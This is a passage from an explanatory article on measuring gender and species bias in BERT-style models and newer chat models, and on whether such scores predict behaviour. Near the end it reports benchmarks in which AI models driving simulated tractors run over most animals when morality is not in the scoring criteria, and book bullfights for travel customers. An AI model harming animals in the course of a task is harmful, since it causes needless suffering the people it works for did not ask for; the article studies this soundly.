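Other completions in the article come from writing habits. The most likely birth years include 1800, 1900 and 2000, because books and Wikipedia mention round numbers more often. When a sentence starts with a year, the gap between BERT's predictions for "he" and "she" shrinks by about the same amount for every job as the year changes from 1908 to 2018. Accounting actually went from mostly men to mostly women, while other jobs changed much less. BERT seems to have learned a general trend but not the history of each job.

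The article also describes Zari, a version of BERT with extra training on sentences that swap gendered nouns, such as "lady" and "gentleman". Zari gives "he" and "she" equal probability for both doctors and nurses. But the swaps left out names, and Zari still links masculine names with doctors almost as strongly as BERT does, which a test using only pronouns would miss.

### A score for gender

Kurita and colleagues score such comparisons by applying their correction for prior probability to "he" and to "she" in a sentence like "____ is a programmer", then subtracting the second result from the first. A positive score means that "programmer" raises the probability of "he" more than the probability of "she".

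They first tried the method on word lists from psychological tests of people's implicit associations, such as men with careers and women with families. It found a significant association in all five comparisons, whereas comparing BERT's internal vectors found none. Then they counted how many words in four other lists had a positive score:

| List | Share leaning towards "he" |
|---|---|
| Job titles of the best-paid employees of a Maryland county | 88.5% |
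| Technical skills from job descriptions | 84.0% |
| Positive traits | 80.0% |
| Negative traits | 78.9% |

Kurita and colleagues conclude that BERT strongly prefers male pronouns, and they worry about its use in sorting job applications. But in the two rows for traits, BERT leans male for good and bad traits alike, so much of the lean may come from the template or the correction rather than from the traits. The figure for jobs is only about nine points higher, and there is no list of low-paid jobs to compare it with.

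The share of traits that count as male or female also ignores how strongly each trait leans. Suppose the prior, measured with the trait hidden, makes "he" twice as likely as "she". A trait that raises the ratio to 2.1 then counts as male, and so does one that raises it to ten. A small shift in the prior could therefore change the classification of many words. Comparing two jobs in the same template avoids this problem because they share a prior.

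In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) show how easily the shares change when the template is reworded. They scored positive and negative traits with RoBERTa base, using Kurita and colleagues' template and four rewordings of it.

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| He/She is ____ | 21.7% | 21.1% |
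| He/She was ____ | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| He/She can be described as ____ | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of the four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

Changing "is" to "was" turns a model that leans female into one that leans male. The original template also gives about 21% for RoBERTa and about 80% for BERT, and it's hard to believe that the two models learned opposite associations with men and women. Positive and negative traits move together each time, as they would if the template shifted the zero point for all of them. The shares can't show whether the order of the traits also changed. If "brave" leaned more male than "gentle" in every template, the score would still be useful for ranking words.

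*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), a concurrent paper, reported consistent results with more models and other kinds of rewording. The score has stayed in use despite these results. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) includes it in a set of tests for European languages.

### Animals as things or as persons

Speciesism is treating beings worse because of their species, without justification. Some writers on animal ethics argue that calling an animal "it", or writing "which" instead of "who", treats the animal as an object. In *Speciesist Language and Nonhuman Animal Bias in English Masked Language Models* (2022), Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki tested whether such wording changes what a model predicts about the animal.

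They took 46 one-word names, including "human", from an online list of animals, keeping those that appear more than 20,000 times in English Wikipedia. The models were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, plus DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT. For each name they did the following:

1. Write two "person" sentences, "She is a chicken who is ____" and the same with "He".
2. Write six "thing" sentences, such as "It is a chicken which is ____" and "This is a chicken that is ____".
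3. Average each word's probability over each group, and take the logarithm of the "thing" average divided by the "person" average.
4. Drop words that changed little, and words whose probability was below one divided by the size of the vocabulary in both groups.

These are the words that changed most for BERT:

| Name | More likely in "thing" sentences | More likely in "person" sentences |
|---|---|---|
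| chicken | slaughtered, a swear word, stamped, reproduced, ripe | clumsy, mute, sarcastic, psychic, superhero |
| turkey | stamped, slaughtered, beef, ripe, viable | mute, clumsy, psychic, sarcastic, deaf |
| cat | two forms of a swear word, reproduced, violated, ripe | sarcastic, mute, Ninja, clumsy, unnamed |
| human | ourselves, worth, ours, yours, our | bisexual, Ninja, sarcastic, blonde, lesbian |

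RoBERTa's "thing" words included "dried" and "harvested" for chickens and pigs, and "processed" for turkeys.

No standard list of words harmful to animals existed, so Takeshita and colleagues marked by hand the completions they judged harmful, and gave no overall count. They also ran the completions through VADER, a program that rates words as positive, negative or neutral. It rated most of them neutral. In every model except BERT, the share of negative words was larger for the "person" sentences, the opposite of what they had expected. However, VADER is unreliable here, since it rates "killed" as negative but "slaughtered" as neutral.

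The lists show which words changed most, not which words BERT ranked highest. A word that BERT gave a probability of about 1 in 30,000 could qualify, so "slaughtered" may be a very unlikely completion for "It is a chicken which is ____". Some of the words have little to do with the animal. "Ripe" appears for cats and horses as well as chickens, and "sarcastic" appears for humans, so that word probably comes from the phrases "She is a" and "who is". "Slaughtered" is better evidence because, among the nine names with published lists for BERT, it is in the top five only for chicken, pig and turkey.

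Takeshita and colleagues then grouped the names by how many of these words they shared. In BERT and RoBERTa, most farm animals ended up close together, while the two smaller models separated them less clearly. Pigs and turkeys aren't closely related, but people use them in similar ways, so these models seem to have picked up a category that a taxonomy of species wouldn't contain.

A second experiment used real sentences from Books3, a large collection of published books. Takeshita and colleagues hid the "who", "whose", "whom", "that" or "which" that referred to an animal and checked which type the model preferred:

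bias = (share of "who" sentences where it prefers "that" or "which") − (share of "that" or "which" sentences where it prefers "who")

Here "who" includes "whose" and "whom". A model that made the first mistake in 40% of cases and the second in 10% would have a bias of 0.3. All four models had a negative bias for "human" and a positive one for "chicken" and "turkey". BERT and RoBERTa also had a positive bias for "dog" and "cat", which Takeshita and colleagues had not expected.

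The researchers suggest that "dog" and "cat" are general names, whereas "Persian" and "Newfoundland", which had a negative bias, bring to mind individuals. A simpler explanation is that a Persian who does something is usually a person. In RoBERTa's ranking, the five names closest to "human" are "persian", "molly", "newfoundland", "bombay" and "robin", all of which are also names of people or places. In a later study, two of the three researchers dropped four of these five names, judging them unlikely to refer to animals.

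The bias for each animal largely followed how often Wikipedia and BERT's training books used "that" or "which" for it. The correlations were 0.77 for BERT, 0.81 for DistilBERT, 0.74 for ALBERT and 0.55 for RoBERTa, which was trained on much more text. The bias may therefore reflect only English usage, and not anything further the models encode about animals.

Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects only differences between the two wordings. It would miss "slaughtered" if the word were equally likely for "a chicken who is" and "a chicken which is". They also tested only English, and note that texts other than books might give different results.

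### Whether the scores predict behavior

Hugging Face's page warns that RoBERTa's bias will affect every model built from it. Kurita and colleagues tested for a similar effect in a program that used BERT's vectors to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. The program gave female pronouns a 13.9% chance of referring to neither person, compared with 11.5% for male ones. It failed to match female pronouns to either person more often in passages on topics that their bias score rated as more male. This correlation was weak (0.207), although the paper's introduction describes the two as highly correlated.

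Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They raised and lowered the gender bias in sets of word vectors, used the vectors to build programs that resolve pronouns and detect hate speech, and measured whether the programs' errors became more or less biased too. In most conditions, the bias in the vectors and the bias in the errors had no correlation or a negative one. However, they used the fixed word vectors of word2vec and fastText and measured bias by comparing those vectors, so their results are only indirect evidence about template scores for BERT.

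Part of the mismatch came from measuring different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both measures and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but little or none for hate speech. Even when the vectors showed no bias, the pronoun program's F1 scores differed by about 0.1.

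*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) supports the same conclusion. An internal measure of gender bias had correlated strongly with errors in an application, but no longer did when the researchers computed it on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). This is a problem for templates, because sentences like "He is a programmer" rarely resemble the text an application handles. The title of a 2026 paper, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, suggests that the problem persists.

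A template also contains no information about the person except a name or a pronoun, so the model can rely only on associations. A job application contains much more information, which a model might use instead. Template scores are therefore better for finding associations worth testing than for predicting how much harm a model will do in use.

### Newer models and animals

In *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024), Takeshita and Rzepka asked chat models whether 163 actions, such as eating chicken liver, were morally wrong. GPT-4 labeled only one action wrong, but it labeled 62% wrong when the question mentioned veganism and anti-speciesism. The same change raised the share that GPT-3.5 labeled wrong from 5.5% to 12.3%.

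In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) had four chat models continue phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. The models went along with the phrase 59% of the time on average for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. Unlike BERT, these models can refuse, so the results reflect their later training as well as the text they learned from.

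Probabilities alone can't show whether a model has learned an attitude or only the vocabulary that goes with it. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) makes this point about tests of animal welfare, where a model may favor a sentence just because its words are familiar. The paper therefore compares pairs of answers that share most of their words but reach different conclusions. The same caution applies to the completion "slaughtered", because the word is common both in texts that defend farming and in texts that condemn it.

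Two benchmarks from 2026 test what models do. In one, *HarvestBench* by Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, nine models drive tractors and must choose between running over an animal, which carries no penalty, and steering around it, which usually takes a little extra fuel. All nine ran over wild animals more often than farm animals. This looks like the reverse of what Jotautaitė and colleagues found, possibly because the wild animals here were species like boars and opossums, not cats and dolphins. The models may also have treated the farm animals as the family's property.

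The instructions mattered far more than the animals' species. When the instructions listed morality among the scoring criteria, five of the six models that reasoned before answering killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. When morality wasn't listed, all six killed more than 84%.

The other benchmark, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, by Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, has ten models book trips for customers who don't mention animal welfare. The models avoided harmful options 19% to 65% of the time, while random choice would avoid them 65% of the time. But the harmful option was always the closest match to the request, so a low score may only mean that a model followed the request. When the instructions described a company that cares about animals, the avoidance rate rose by 48 percentage points on average.
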